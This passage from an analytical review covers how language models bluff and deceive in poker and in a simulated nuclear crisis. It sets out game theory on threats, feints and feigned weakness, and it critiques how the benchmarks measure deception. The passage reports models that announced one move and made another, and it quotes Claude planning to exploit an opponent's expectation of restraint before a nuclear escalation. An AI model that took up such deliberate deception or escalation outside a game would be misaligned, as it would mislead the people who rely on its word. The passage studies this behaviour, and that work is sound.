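Newer models have since replaced most of these, but progress up to that point was rapid. GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands. Less than three years later, GPT-5.3 lost 16. Grok 4, which had the best bluffing score in Poker Arena, did little better here than a program that folds every hand. The three weakest models did much worse than that program, so their losses must have come from chips they put into the pot and then lost, not from folding too readily at the start of a hand.

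Provost and colleagues describe a betting pattern that looks like too little bluffing, though they don't report how often the models bluffed or folded. When the program raised before the flop, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best hands and called with almost everything else. An attentive opponent could therefore fold whenever GPT-5.3 raised again. More generally, the models seemed to choose the best move for the hand they held, without accounting for what else they might have held. They rarely varied their play with similar hands, which made them predictable.

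The models might play differently against other opponents. The prompt described their opponent as a solver that tries to play an equilibrium strategy, and against such an opponent a model gains nothing by getting its bluffing rate exactly right.

Some apparent bluffs may be mistakes about the cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Claude Opus 4.5 once described a board with one king as having two, and considered bluffing that it held a king before deciding to check. A researcher who looked only at the cards and bets could easily mistake such an error for deception.

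### How many hands a ranking needs

The number of hands needed for a reliable poker ranking depends on how closely matched the players are. The uncertainty in a player's average result shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so halving it takes four times as many hands.

In Provost and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro lost 14 more big blinds per 100 hands than GPT-5.3, a gap large enough to detect with 5,000 luck-adjusted hands. GPT-5.4 lost only 1.8 more than GPT-5.3, and detecting a difference that small would take far more hands. If the smaller gap is real, each model would need to play roughly 140,000 hands before the gap was twice its standard error, and about ten times as many without the correction for luck.

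The actual results in the table show GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both well ahead of one of the strongest poker programs in the world after 5,000 hands, although the program was a much better player than either. Someone who counted only chips would have wrongly concluded that the two language models could beat it.

Poker Arena used only 1,000 hands and no such correction. At the rate it was winning, Grok would have needed about 3,000 hands for its profit to reach twice its standard error. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 finished so close together that separating them would take more than five million hands, if their measured averages are right. The order of the models in the middle of that table is therefore almost meaningless.

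Vals AI describes its 100-hand games as extremely noisy. The model that came first in one seating went out early in another, and a single model's final chip count varied widely with the shuffle. To reduce the noise, the organisers repeated the same shuffles with the models in different seats. *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), an informal report on 1,000-hand matches between six models, found that GPT-5.2 won 143 big blinds per 100 hands. A margin that large probably reflects some real difference in skill, though the opponents' weakness contributes to it as much as the winner's strength.

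Bluffing statistics need even more hands, because bluffs are rare. To measure a success rate like Grok's to within 10 percentage points, a researcher would need about 85 bluffs. At six bluffs per 1,000 hands, that means about 14,000 hands for each model. Researchers could use fewer hands by repeatedly placing models in situations where a good player sometimes bluffs and counting how often they bluff.

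### When the reasoning and the move disagree

A model can write that its hand is weak and still bet for no good reason. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models' written reasoning with their play. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, held a three and a ten. It correctly wrote that the hand was weak and that it should fold, but then it raised.

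Nothing in the model's reasoning suggested that this raise was meant to make the opponent fold, though it looks like a bluff. Poker Arena's test of intent could have counted a similar raise after the flop as a deliberate bluff, because the model had clearly recognized that its hand was weak. A better test would check whether the model's stated reason for raising was to make the opponent fold.

Dai and colleagues call this mismatch a "knowing-doing gap". They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 20 pieces of reasoning from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2. In Leduc hold'em, scores for consistency between reasoning and action ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.87 for GPT-4.1-mini itself. These scores suggest the gap was fairly small, though GPT-4.1-mini was rating its own reasoning as well as that of other models. Factual errors were a bigger problem for the smaller models, and Qwen2.5-3B scored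 only 0.18 for accuracy. Larger models also made factual errors. GPT-4o, for example, called a king and a ten weak and preferred to fold, though the hand had about a 60% chance of winning.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, avoided the need for a judge by asking models for numerical beliefs. Three models played five small games, including Kuhn's three-card poker, Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice. At each decision, the model chose a move and then, in response to a separate prompt, gave probabilities for what its opponent was hiding. The researchers compared these with the equilibrium posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach if the opponent were playing an equilibrium strategy.

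They measured the difference with total variation distance. For two sets of probabilities p and q, this is

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no possibilities in common. Suppose a player in Kuhn's game holds the 2 and passes, and her opponent then bets. At equilibrium, he always bets with the 3 and bluffs with the 1 a third of the time, so there is a 75% chance that he has the 3 and a 25% chance that he is bluffing. If the player learns nothing from the bet and still thinks both cards are equally likely, she thinks a bluff is twice as likely as it really is. Her distance from the equilibrium posterior is then ½(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.25.

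On average across the games, the three models' stated beliefs differed from the equilibrium posterior by 0.250 to 0.288. This was closer than assigning every possibility the same probability, but not as close as starting with the correct probabilities and ignoring everything the opponent did. Some opponents were not playing an equilibrium strategy, so a model could have read one of them correctly and still scored poorly.

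The researchers also checked whether each move was the best response to the model's stated belief. The models' moves passed 39% to 53% of the time, while random moves would have passed about 36% to 38% of the time. But in games where a model's moves usually depended on what it could see, Qwen2.5-14B beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral-Nemo by 17, while OLMo-2-13B did slightly worse than chance.

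In some games, a model's moves did not depend on its cards. In Kuhn poker, whenever OLMo had the same options, it made the same move whichever card it held. Mistral did the same in Leduc hold'em. A player who bets every card isn't bluffing in any useful sense when it bets a bad one, because it isn't choosing to represent a bad card as a good one.

These models are small, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to the much larger ones in the poker tournaments. The results also depend on how the researchers ran the models. In the main experiment, the models always produced their most likely answer, which makes it hard for them to vary their play. When the researchers allowed a little randomness, the cases in which a model's moves never responded to the situation fell from 16 to 5, out of 46. With an earlier version of the prompt, it was Mistral that ignored its card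 in Kuhn's game, while OLMo mostly responded to its own.

The mismatch between beliefs and moves could also have arisen because the prompt that asked for beliefs told the model to assume an unexploitable opponent, while the prompt that asked for a move did not. Kingston and colleagues therefore treat the mismatch as an inconsistency in behaviour, and don't claim that a model held one belief internally and acted against it.

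### Training a model to play better

Programs such as CFR learn to bluff by playing against themselves, so language models might too. Dai and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained the model to imitate about 5,000 expert decisions. A near-equilibrium program chose the moves, and another language model wrote the explanations. The model then played against itself, with a reward based only on each game's result.

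The outcome depended on the game. The table shows the average number of chips each version won or lost in a set of 100 games against one opponent. The opponents included poker programs and other language models.

| Training | Kuhn's game | Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| None | −28.8 | −47.9 |
| Imitation, then self-play | +10.7 | −72.6 |
| Imitation, then a reward for each move | +17.1 | −9.8 |

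The model improved greatly after self-play in Kuhn poker, where a player makes at most two decisions. In Leduc hold'em, a longer game, it played worse after self-play than it had without any training. Dai and colleagues think the reward was too sparse. If a model bluffs early in a hand and loses at the end, the result doesn't show whether the cause was the bluff, a later move or bad luck. The more successful version received a reward for each move, based on how highly a near-equilibrium program scored it.

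After self-play, the model's explanations in Leduc hold'em sounded much more expert, even though it was losing more chips. Its score for strategic reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.89 out of 2, while its factual accuracy barely changed. The model probably learned the language of expert poker from the examples it imitated. Fluent talk about ranges and pot odds is therefore weak evidence that a model knows when to bluff.

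The model got much better results with access to a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium moves. In this system, called ToolPoker, the model sends the solver a description of the situation and gets back a recommended move, along with figures such as the chance of winning. The model uses these to write its explanation and choose its move. Training rewarded the model for matching the solver's move and for using the tool correctly.

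Against four poker programs, the untrained model lost an average of 73 chips in Leduc hold'em and 122 in limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. With ToolPoker, it won an average of 7 and 45 chips. It still lost to the near-equilibrium program, by 3 chips in Leduc and 5 in Texas hold'em, which the researchers attribute to occasional mistakes in calling the solver. Each match lasted only 100 games, so the small differences are unreliable, but the overall improvement is large.

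ToolPoker can bluff well because the solver decides when to bluff. This approach is practical for poker, but it doesn't show that the language model has learned to judge when a bluff will work, and it can't be used in games that nobody has built a solver for.

The self-play experiment doesn't show whether the model learned to bluff at a sensible rate, since Dai and colleagues judged it by its chips and its explanations. Kuhn's game would be a good test because its correct strategy is known exactly. Researchers could deal the trained model a 1 several hundred times as the second player, have its opponent pass, and see whether it bets about a third of the time.

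## When a threat or a show of restraint should be believed

A poker player loses chips when a bluff fails, but players in crisis and alliance games can often threaten or reassure each other without committing any resources. Whether an opponent should believe such a message depends on how far the players' interests overlap and on what the sender would lose if the message proved false.

### Messages that cost nothing

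Suppose an attacker will land at one of two harbours, and a defender can guard only one. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. Before landing, the attacker announces "north". If defenders usually believed such announcements, attackers would say north and land in the south. If defenders usually assumed the opposite, attackers would tell the truth. The outcome is stable only if the defender learns nothing useful from the announcement, so a rational defender ignores it.

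Cheap talk can carry information when interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

For example, an ally might need up to 100,000 troops, with every number equally likely, and only the ally knows how many. Its partner wants to send exactly the number needed, but the ally would like 10,000 more than that. If the partner believed exact figures, the ally would inflate them. But a vaguer code can work, in which the ally says "few" if it needs fewer than 30,000 and "many" if it needs more. The partner then sends the middle of that range, 15,000 or 65,000. An ally that needs 20,000 would like 30,000, which is closer to 15,000 than to 65,000, so it truthfully says "few".

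A code with three levels could work if the ally wanted only 5,000 extra troops, but no code would work if it wanted 25,000 extra or more. This fits Crawford and Sobel's general result that messages can be more informative when the two players' goals are more similar. But even close allies can end up in an equilibrium where the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to say anything meaningful.

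*Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2010) shows that free threats can also be informative when a dispute covers more than one issue. In its model, a threat over one issue is generally most convincing when the sender expects the target to stand firm on that issue and not to give way easily on the other. This is presumably because a bluffer would rather pick an easier issue.

### Why a feint can work

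In 1944, the Allies pretended they would invade France at Calais and then landed in Normandy. The Germans knew that an enemy might lie about its plans, so it is not obvious why a feint would work. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) explains such lies by assuming that some players reason less thoroughly than others and that rational players take this into account.

A simplified version has two kinds of defender. Credulous defenders guard whichever place the attacker names. Rational defenders know how common the credulous ones are and choose the best response. The attacker wins by landing at the unguarded place, but he can't tell which kind of defender he faces. The reasoning then goes as follows:

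1. If every defender is rational, the announcement is useless. The attacker chooses at random and wins half the time.
2. If 60% of defenders are credulous, the attacker can name Calais, land in Normandy and beat all of them.
3. Rational defenders can predict this, so they guard Normandy. The attacker loses to them but still wins 60% of the time. If he told the truth instead, he would win only 40% of the time.
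4. If only 30% of defenders are credulous, an attacker who always lied would win just 30% of the time once the rational defenders had adapted. He does better by lying half the time, which wins half the time.

When many defenders are credulous, the attacker exploits them without fooling the rational ones. If only a few are credulous, the rational defenders' suspicion protects them too, because it stops the attacker from lying more often than he tells the truth. Crawford's full model, which allows for limited reasoning on both sides, also produces both outcomes.

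If one language model repeatedly fools another with false announcements, its success is evidence of the other model's credulity as well as its own skill at lying. The same lies might fail against a more suspicious opponent.

### How often a threat can be a bluff

A conditional threat has the form "if you cross the river, I will attack". Its credibility is the probability the target assigns to the sender carrying it out. The target can calculate this with Bayes' rule from how common determined senders are and how often each kind of sender makes threats.

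Suppose 30% of senders are resolved, meaning they would attack, and that resolved senders always threaten. The other 70% are unresolved and sometimes bluff. The target loses 10 if it resists a resolved sender, 4 if it yields, and nothing if it resists a bluffer. The threat's credibility, c, is the probability that its sender is resolved. The target loses an average of 10c by resisting, so it should yield when c is above 0.4.

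Let r be the share of senders who are resolved and β the probability that an unresolved sender bluffs. By Bayes' rule,

c = r / (r + (1 − r)β)

Out of 100 senders, 30 are resolved and threaten. If 45 of the 70 unresolved senders also threaten, then 30 of the 75 threats are genuine, and credibility is exactly 0.4, the level below which the target should resist. Unresolved senders can bluff up to about 64% of the time before credibility falls below that level. If all of them bluffed, credibility would be only 0.3, and the target should resist every threat, including the genuine ones.

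If only 10% of senders are resolved, the limit falls to about 17%. The limit also depends on how much the target would lose by yielding to the sender's demand, as the next table shows.

| Share of senders who are resolved | Yielding costs 2 | Yielding costs 4 | Yielding costs 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 17% | 5% |
| 30% | No limit | 64% | 18% |
| 50% | No limit | No limit | 43% |

A sender that asks for less can bluff more often. As in poker, the other side's potential losses determine what share of threats can be bluffs. When the other side loses 4 by yielding, up to 60% of threats can be bluffs, whether 10% or 30% of senders are resolved.

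A target may also resist a threat that it believes. *Goliath's Curse* (2010) argues that giving in can damage a target's reputation. If the target expects to lose more by yielding, including in reputation, than by resisting, it should resist even when it thinks the sender will probably attack. The sender could make up for the damage to the target's reputation by demanding less or offering a payment, but the paper argues that militarily powerful states are more likely to underestimate that damage. Its example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. When a target resists, an experimenter therefore can't conclude that it thought the threat was a bluff.

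The example doesn't yet explain why unresolved senders would stop at 64%. If there were no penalty for a failed bluff, they would all threaten whenever the target might yield, so the target would learn nothing from a threat and threats would lose their effect. But suppose a successful bluff gains 4 and a failed one loses 6. If the target yields to 60% of threats, an unresolved sender gains nothing on average by bluffing, so it has no reason to bluff more often.

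### Making a threat costly

A player can make its threats more believable by removing its own ways out. An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has good reason to believe that it will fight. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in the 1950s, and he recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that it first came to him as a graduate student. Reiter (2025) writes in *Introduction*, a book chapter on tied hands and credibility, that the idea addressed a central problem for the United States after 1945, which was how to convince others that it would go to war to defend interests around the world.

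A player can gain credibility by burning bridges, which reduces its freedom of action. Slantchev's lecture notes in *National Security Strategy* (2014) list two other ways: changing one's own future payoffs and manipulating risk. A leader might do the first by staking her reputation on a promise, and the second by taking a step that could start a war by accident.

According to the notes, a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the sender more than the target, contrary to common belief. Suppose the sender would lose 5 by attacking and 8 by backing down, while the target would lose only 3 from an attack. The sender will attack if the target resists, so the target should yield to any demand that would make it lose less than 3.

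*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares two kinds of costly signal. A government sinks costs when it spends resources in advance, for instance by mobilizing troops. It ties its hands when it exposes itself to harm that it will suffer only if it backs down, such as public anger over a broken pledge.

Sinking costs can separate resolved governments from unresolved ones. Suppose an unresolved government values a disputed port at 4 and a resolved one values it at 9. If mobilizing costs 5, the unresolved government has no reason to bluff, because it would lose 1 even if it got the port. The resolved government would still gain 4.

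A resolved government loses less by tying its hands than an unresolved one, because it never backs down. But a pledge can also change what a government will do. Suppose an unresolved government would lose 5 by fighting, and a pledge raises its loss from backing down from 0 to 6. After the pledge, it will fight if the target resists, so a threat that began as a bluff has become genuine. This fits Fearon's finding that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

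In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal in equilibrium. A resolved government wants its opponent to give way, so it is willing to signal its resolve through sacrifices that a bluffer wouldn't make. In poker, however, a player with a strong hand has no reason to prove her strength because she wants her opponent to call.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2021) adds two more kinds of cost, those paid in installments and those the sender can later reduce. Before calling a message between language models a costly signal, a researcher would need to find a rule in the game that creates such a cost, since a fierce tone isn't enough.

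### Reputation and the last round

When players meet repeatedly, a sender's record can make a message more credible, even if sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. But a deceiver can build a good record too. In Sobel's 1985 theory of credibility, a listener doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy, and an enemy tells the truth while little is at stake and lies when it can gain the most.

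In a simple example, an adviser speaks in four rounds, with stakes of 1, 1, 1 and 20. A listener who follows true advice gains the stake, and one who follows false advice loses it. An enemy adviser gains what the listener loses and loses what the listener gains. If the enemy lies in the first round, it gains 1, but the listener never trusts it again. If it tells the truth three times and then lies successfully, it loses 3 and gains 20, for a net gain of 17.

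The listener should follow the final piece of advice only if the adviser is more likely than not to be a friend. Suppose 30 out of 100 advisers are friends. If all 70 enemies tell the truth in the early rounds, the listener learns nothing from three truthful messages, and the probability of a friend is still 30%. If 40 of the enemies have already lied, 30 friends and 30 enemies still have a clean record, so the probability rises to 50%. A clean record is therefore informative only if some enemies would have lied by now, and they have little reason to lie when the stakes are low.

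A listener can limit the damage from misplaced trust by raising the stakes gradually, though a patient enemy can still wait until the stakes are high before attacking. A record of empty threats can similarly mislead, because a sender that backed down over something minor may fight over something important.

A known last round makes reputation less valuable. In that round, a player has no future trust to protect, so its past honesty is useful only as evidence of what kind of player it is. If everyone already knows that the player is purely self-interested, its record provides no evidence either. Nobody should then trust it in the last round, so it gains nothing by protecting its reputation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

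Reinhard Selten described a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. Starting a price war costs the store more than sharing the market. The store therefore has no reason to fight in the last town, with no later competitors to deter, and the same logic rules out fighting in every earlier town. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds a little uncertainty about the store's payoffs. If there is even a slight chance that the store prefers to fight, an ordinary store can gain by fighting early, because later competitors may then stay away.

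Players may behave differently depending on whether they know when the game will end. A language-model agent that knows a game has 20 turns has less reason to keep its word on turn 19 than on turn 2. If it keeps every promise until turn 18 and then breaks one, it may have planned to break it from the start or responded to the approaching end.

### Why a strong player might hide its strength

In all the examples so far, a resolved sender has wanted the target to know that it is resolved. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) explains why such a sender might prefer to hide its resolve. A convincing threat may make the target give way, but it also warns the target to prepare. If the target prepares and then refuses, the sender has to fight a harder war.

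Slantchev's main example is China's entry into the Korean War. In autumn 1950, the United States was deciding whether to advance into North Korea. China objected through state media and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted, but it made no obvious preparations for a major war. In late November, American commanders estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. But China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They hid during the day, and those who had to march in daylight had orders to stand still when aircraft passed. The United Nations forces began a new offensive on 24 November, and a Chinese counterattack shattered it.

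China might have deterred the advance by showing its army. But the United Nations forces had far superior air power, and a visible army would have given them a target and a reason to prepare.

In Slantchev's model, a sender demands a share of a prize, and the target accepts or refuses. If the target refuses, it decides whether to arm itself further, and then the two go to war. The winner takes the whole prize. Only the sender knows whether it is strong or weak.

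In a numerical example of the model, a strong sender wins 90% of wars against an unprepared target and 60% against an armed one, while a weak sender wins 20% and 15%. Each side loses 5% of the prize's value by going to war, and the target loses another 10% by arming. The target therefore benefits from arming only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the sender is strong.

A weak sender always makes a small demand. A strong sender can make the same small demand or a larger one that reveals its strength. The table shows one equilibrium, with the results as percentages of the prize.

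| | Small demand | Large demand |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the prize demanded | 39 | 75 |
| Chance that the target refuses | 40% | 88% |
| Does the target arm if it refuses? | No | Yes |
| Strong sender's result from war, after costs | 85 | 55 |
| Strong sender's average result | 57 | 57 |

The strong sender does equally well with either demand. The large demand gives it a better settlement, but the target usually refuses and arms. The small demand gives it a poor settlement but leaves the target unprepared if there is a war. With these numbers, the strong sender prefers that the target refuse the small demand, because it gets more from fighting an unprepared opponent (85) than from settling (39).

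The number of weak senders limits how often strong ones can feign weakness by making a small demand. Suppose 40 out of 100 senders are strong. If 15 of them make the small demand along with the 60 weak senders, the chance that a small demand comes from a strong sender is 15 out of 75, or 20%, and the target still has no reason to arm. A strong sender therefore feigns weakness 15 times out of 40, or 37.5% of the time. If 80 out of 100 senders were strong, only five of them could join the 20 weak ones without giving the target a reason to arm, and the rate would fall to about 6%.

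Weak senders benefit as well. If the target were certain that a sender was weak, that sender could safely demand at most 25% of the prize. Weak senders can instead demand 39% because the target suspects that some small demands come from strong senders.

Feigned restraint also becomes rarer when being caught unprepared is more dangerous for the target. The target then arms at a lower level of suspicion, which makes surprise harder to achieve, even though a strong sender would gain more from it. When arming is more expensive, the target needs stronger evidence before it arms, so the sender can hide its strength more often.

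The target can't safely treat silence or a modest demand as proof of weakness, because the other side may be hiding its strength. This deception can also make the crisis harder for the deceiver to resolve. If it has made the target overconfident, the deceiver can't treat the target's bold moves as evidence of real strength.

The model doesn't prove this is why China hid its army. Slantchev acknowledges that his account leaves out domestic politics in both countries, and that war may already have been unavoidable by November. Historians also disagree about whether China's warnings were credible and whether China wanted to fight. But the mechanism applies to any game in which a warning helps the opponent prepare. Slantchev suggests it may explain secret defensive alliances, which can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about them but can leave that enemy unprepared.

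### When each kind of misrepresentation should work

A bluff is most likely to succeed when strong players are common and would send the same signal as the bluffer, and when the opponent would lose little by giving way. A bluffer should therefore make modest demands and avoid opponents who fear for their reputations. It should also avoid contests where a strong player could easily make a sacrifice to prove its strength, because the bluffer's failure to do so would look suspicious.

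Feigned restraint works only if there are enough weak players for a strong one to pass as weak, and if the opponent finds precautions burdensome. It can work against a fully rational opponent. But it makes sense only if surprise is worth more than the chance to deter the opponent, so a player that mainly wants to avoid a fight should usually show its strength.

In a game of pure conflict, a false announcement of the next move works only on credulous opponents. In the two-harbour example, lying every time helps the attacker only if more than half of the defenders are credulous.

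A false promise can work only if the players share some interest, since otherwise the other player would have no reason to believe it. Breaking the promise is worthwhile when the gain is larger than the value of the cooperation that would follow. Suppose a player can gain 20 by betraying an ally, while each further turn of cooperation is worth 3. Betrayal would sacrifice 30 with ten turns left but only 15 with five turns left, so it becomes worthwhile as the game nears its end. An ally who can do the same calculation should start guarding its border before only five turns remain.

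## Threats and false signals in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is an unusually detailed record of language models threatening each other. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three models lead rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

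The models often announced one move and made another, and Payne concludes that they deceived each other with some skill. The evidence for false signals is good, but the evidence that those signals fooled anyone or won games is much weaker. A player probably sees its rival's announcement only after both have moved, and the rules give territory to whichever side escalates further, even if nobody was fooled.

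### The crisis game

The two imaginary states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta has 347 warheads but a far larger army. Seven scenarios give reasons for the crisis, such as a dispute over minerals or a test of an alliance.

Each turn, a model assesses the situation, including how far it can trust its opponent's words, then forecasts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a signal and an action. The signal consists of an announced move, a public statement and a declaration of resolve, which often takes the form of a conditional threat. The action can differ from the announced move. Both sides act simultaneously.

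The players choose from a ladder of 30 options. Each has a numerical value that the models don't see. The table gives some examples.

| Value | Option | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete Surrender | Withdraws and pays reparations |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | Moves its forces back to where they began |
| 40 | Military Posturing | Holds large exercises |
| 80 | Major Conventional Operations | Launches a full-scale assault |
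| 100 | Maximum Conventional Effort | Fights an all-out conventional war |
| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | Announces that it is considering nuclear weapons |
| 350 | Nuclear Threat | Targets the opponent's forces and demands withdrawal |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Strikes a military target with a tactical weapon |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Targets major cities and demands surrender |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Attacks the capital and population centres |

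Players also see a record of the opponent's last five turns, which lists each announced move next to the actual one and marks whether they matched. If a nuclear-level move went far beyond the announcement, a separate record keeps it longer, with a weight that falls by about 15% per turn.

### How a player gains territory

The territorial balance starts at or near zero. Each turn, it shifts towards the player with the higher action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A player wins outright with a lead of 5 points. If neither player does, the one ahead at the end wins.

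Suppose Alpha launches a full-scale assault (80) while Beta announces that it is considering nuclear weapons (125). Beta gains territory without firing anything, and would gain more with a Nuclear Threat (350). In the examples from the theory of threats, a bluffer gained only if its target backed down, but the rules of this simulation award territory for a threat even if the target doesn't believe it.

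Another rule limits what the largest threats can gain. Until one side uses a tactical nuclear weapon, the two strategic threats (850 and 950) count as only 350. If Beta threatens Alpha's cities while Alpha launches its assault, the gap is 270 points before the first nuclear strike and 770 after it.

Payne included this rule so that a state would have to show its willingness to use nuclear weapons before its strategic threats carried full weight. But the scoring adds this weight regardless of what the opponent thinks of the threat. The rule also gives a player that plans to make strategic threats a reason to use a small nuclear weapon first.

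In the whole tournament, no model chose any of the eight concessions, the options scored below zero. The mildest action chosen, Return to Start Line, made up only 6.9% of actions. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, an informal blog post written with help from a language model, objects that the models were just following the rules of a zero-sum game that gave no reward for making peace.

This is a strong objection to treating victories as proof of skilful deception, but it explains less well why the models escalated. They couldn't see the ladder's numbers, and Payne acknowledges that the code doesn't spell out an ultimate goal. Some prompts did encourage escalation, though. In the minerals scenario, players were told that whoever held more territory on turn 15 would take everything, and in the alliance scenario, they were warned that backing down would drive allies away.

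### Bluffs and feigned restraint

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other on the ladder. The table shows how often each model's actions matched.

| Model | Matched | Action below signal | Action above signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 14.8% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 25.8% | 24.2% |

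A player whose action is less severe than its signal may be bluffing, as when it announces a nuclear threat and then launches only a conventional assault. A player whose action is more severe than its signal may be feigning restraint, as when it announces a conventional assault and then uses a nuclear weapon. When their actions didn't match their signals, Claude more often feigned restraint and GPT-5.2 more often bluffed. Gemini did both about equally, and did each more often than Claude or GPT-5.2.

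When a model's signal and action differ, a change of mind is a less likely explanation in this simulation than in games where players talk first and move later, because the model picks both in the same step with the same information. The rate at which signals match actions is still an imperfect measure of deception.

The game sometimes raises a nuclear-level action by accident, which can make a true signal look false. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced an Expanded Nuclear Campaign (725) and chose exactly that, but an accident turned it into Strategic Nuclear War (1000). Payne lists the turn as a signal of 725 and an action of 1000, and presents it as the moment when GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, even though its signal matched the action it chose. The tournament had 46 such accidents. If the match rates also use the final action, accidents could explain up to 46 of the roughly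 105 cases in which an action exceeded its signal.

The 50-point margin is also a problem because the steps on the ladder are uneven. A player that announces exercises (40) but launches a full-scale assault (80) counts as having kept its word, while a player that announces a nuclear test (250) but makes a Nuclear Threat (350) counts as having broken it, even though its action was only one step above its announcement.

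The match rates also do not capture bluffs in which the action is itself a threat. Claude reached the level of strategic threats in 64% of its games, but it never chose Strategic Nuclear War. In one game, it wrote that such a threat "demonstrates our resolve without actually using strategic weapons". If Claude would never have carried out the threat, it was bluffing, even when its action matched the move it had announced.

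### Claude's signals at higher levels

Payne's main evidence for a deliberate strategy is that Claude's honesty seemed to vary with the stakes. The table groups Claude's actions by how high they were on the escalation ladder.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched | Action below signal | Action above signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200–500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
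| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

According to Payne, Claude built trust while little was at stake and then used that trust to surprise its opponents. This would resemble the enemy adviser in Sobel's theory, who tells the truth until a lie would gain enough. But grouping the results by action produces some of this pattern automatically.

If a player chooses its signal and its action independently at random, each is equally likely to be low, middle or high. Its signal will then be lower than its action two thirds of the time when the action is high, and higher two thirds of the time when the action is low. A player with no strategy would therefore seem to bluff at low levels and feign restraint at high ones.

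The published percentages suggest that Claude went further than its low-level announcements at most about 22% of the time. They are consistent with each other only if about 77% of Claude's actions were low, 17% were middle and 6% were high. Low actions that matched their signals therefore made up about 65% of all its actions, and actions above their signals made up 18%. The 22% figure assumes that every action above its signal followed a low-level announcement, so the true rate may be lower.

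The figures for higher levels are also based on few cases. Claude made about 190 decisions, so roughly 32 of its actions were at the middle level and 12 at the high level. The 60% in the last row represents about seven actions. The steps are also larger at the top of the ladder, so a small departure from the signal is more likely to count as a mismatch there.

Claude sometimes planned to surprise its opponent. In *Shall we play a game?*, an article for his university's website, Payne (2026) quotes Claude's reasoning before one nuclear escalation: "They likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses". This is good evidence that Claude hoped to exploit a mistaken belief. But Claude attributed that belief to its earlier responses, and an opponent could have formed it from Claude's actions alone.

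### When the opponent sees a signal

A false announcement can affect an opponent's move only if the opponent sees it before choosing that move. Payne is inconsistent about whether this happens. When describing the decision process, he says that neither side sees the other's current signal before committing to a move, and that signals appear only in the next turn's record. When describing simultaneous moves, he calls signals a means of communication within the turn and says that opponents decide whether to trust them before seeing what the sender does.

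The first version is probably right, because it agrees with Payne's step-by-step account of a turn, in which signals enter the shared history at the end, and with his example of the record that players see. Payne has published the code, so a programmer could settle the question by checking whether a player's prompt includes its opponent's current signal.

Suppose the first version is correct, and Claude announces a conventional assault on turn 8 but uses a nuclear weapon. Its opponent chooses a turn-8 move without seeing the announcement, then sees the announcement and the nuclear strike together on turn 9. The announcement therefore can't have deceived the opponent about Claude's turn-8 move.

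Signalling could still have an effect through Claude's reputation. A run of signals that match a player's moves might lead its opponent to expect its usual behaviour to continue. This is a much weaker way to mislead an opponent than ordinary lying. If players never see an announcement before the move it describes, they can't act on it in time, even if they trust the player who made it.

Opponents rated Claude's recent signals "highly credible" 51% of the time, GPT-5.2's 52% and Gemini's 21%, roughly in line with how often each model's actions matched its signals. These ratings suggest that the models could recognise an unreliable opponent, but they don't show that any model believed a particular false signal.

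Conditional threats don't have this timing problem. If a player writes on turn 8 that it will retaliate against any nuclear strike, its opponent can read the threat before choosing a move on turn 9. These threats are therefore a better test of whether one model's words influenced another's actions.

### What happened after threats

Payne found 285 conditional threats of the explicit form "if you do X, I will do Y." The opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 77 cases (27%) and stayed at the same level or escalated in the other 208. The table also includes results for nuclear-level actions, which measure something different.

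| What one side did | Cases | Opponent de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Made a conditional threat | 285 | 27% |
| Took an action valued at 125 or more | 268 | 25% |
| Took an action valued at 450 or more (main text) | Not given | 18% |
| Took an action valued at 450 or more (appendix) | 28 | 14% |

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the conditional threats and Claude made 34, which leaves 10 for Gemini. The overall rate therefore mostly reflects GPT-5.2's behavior. Nearly 80 of its threats could have come from one game, in which it played a copy of itself for 40 turns.

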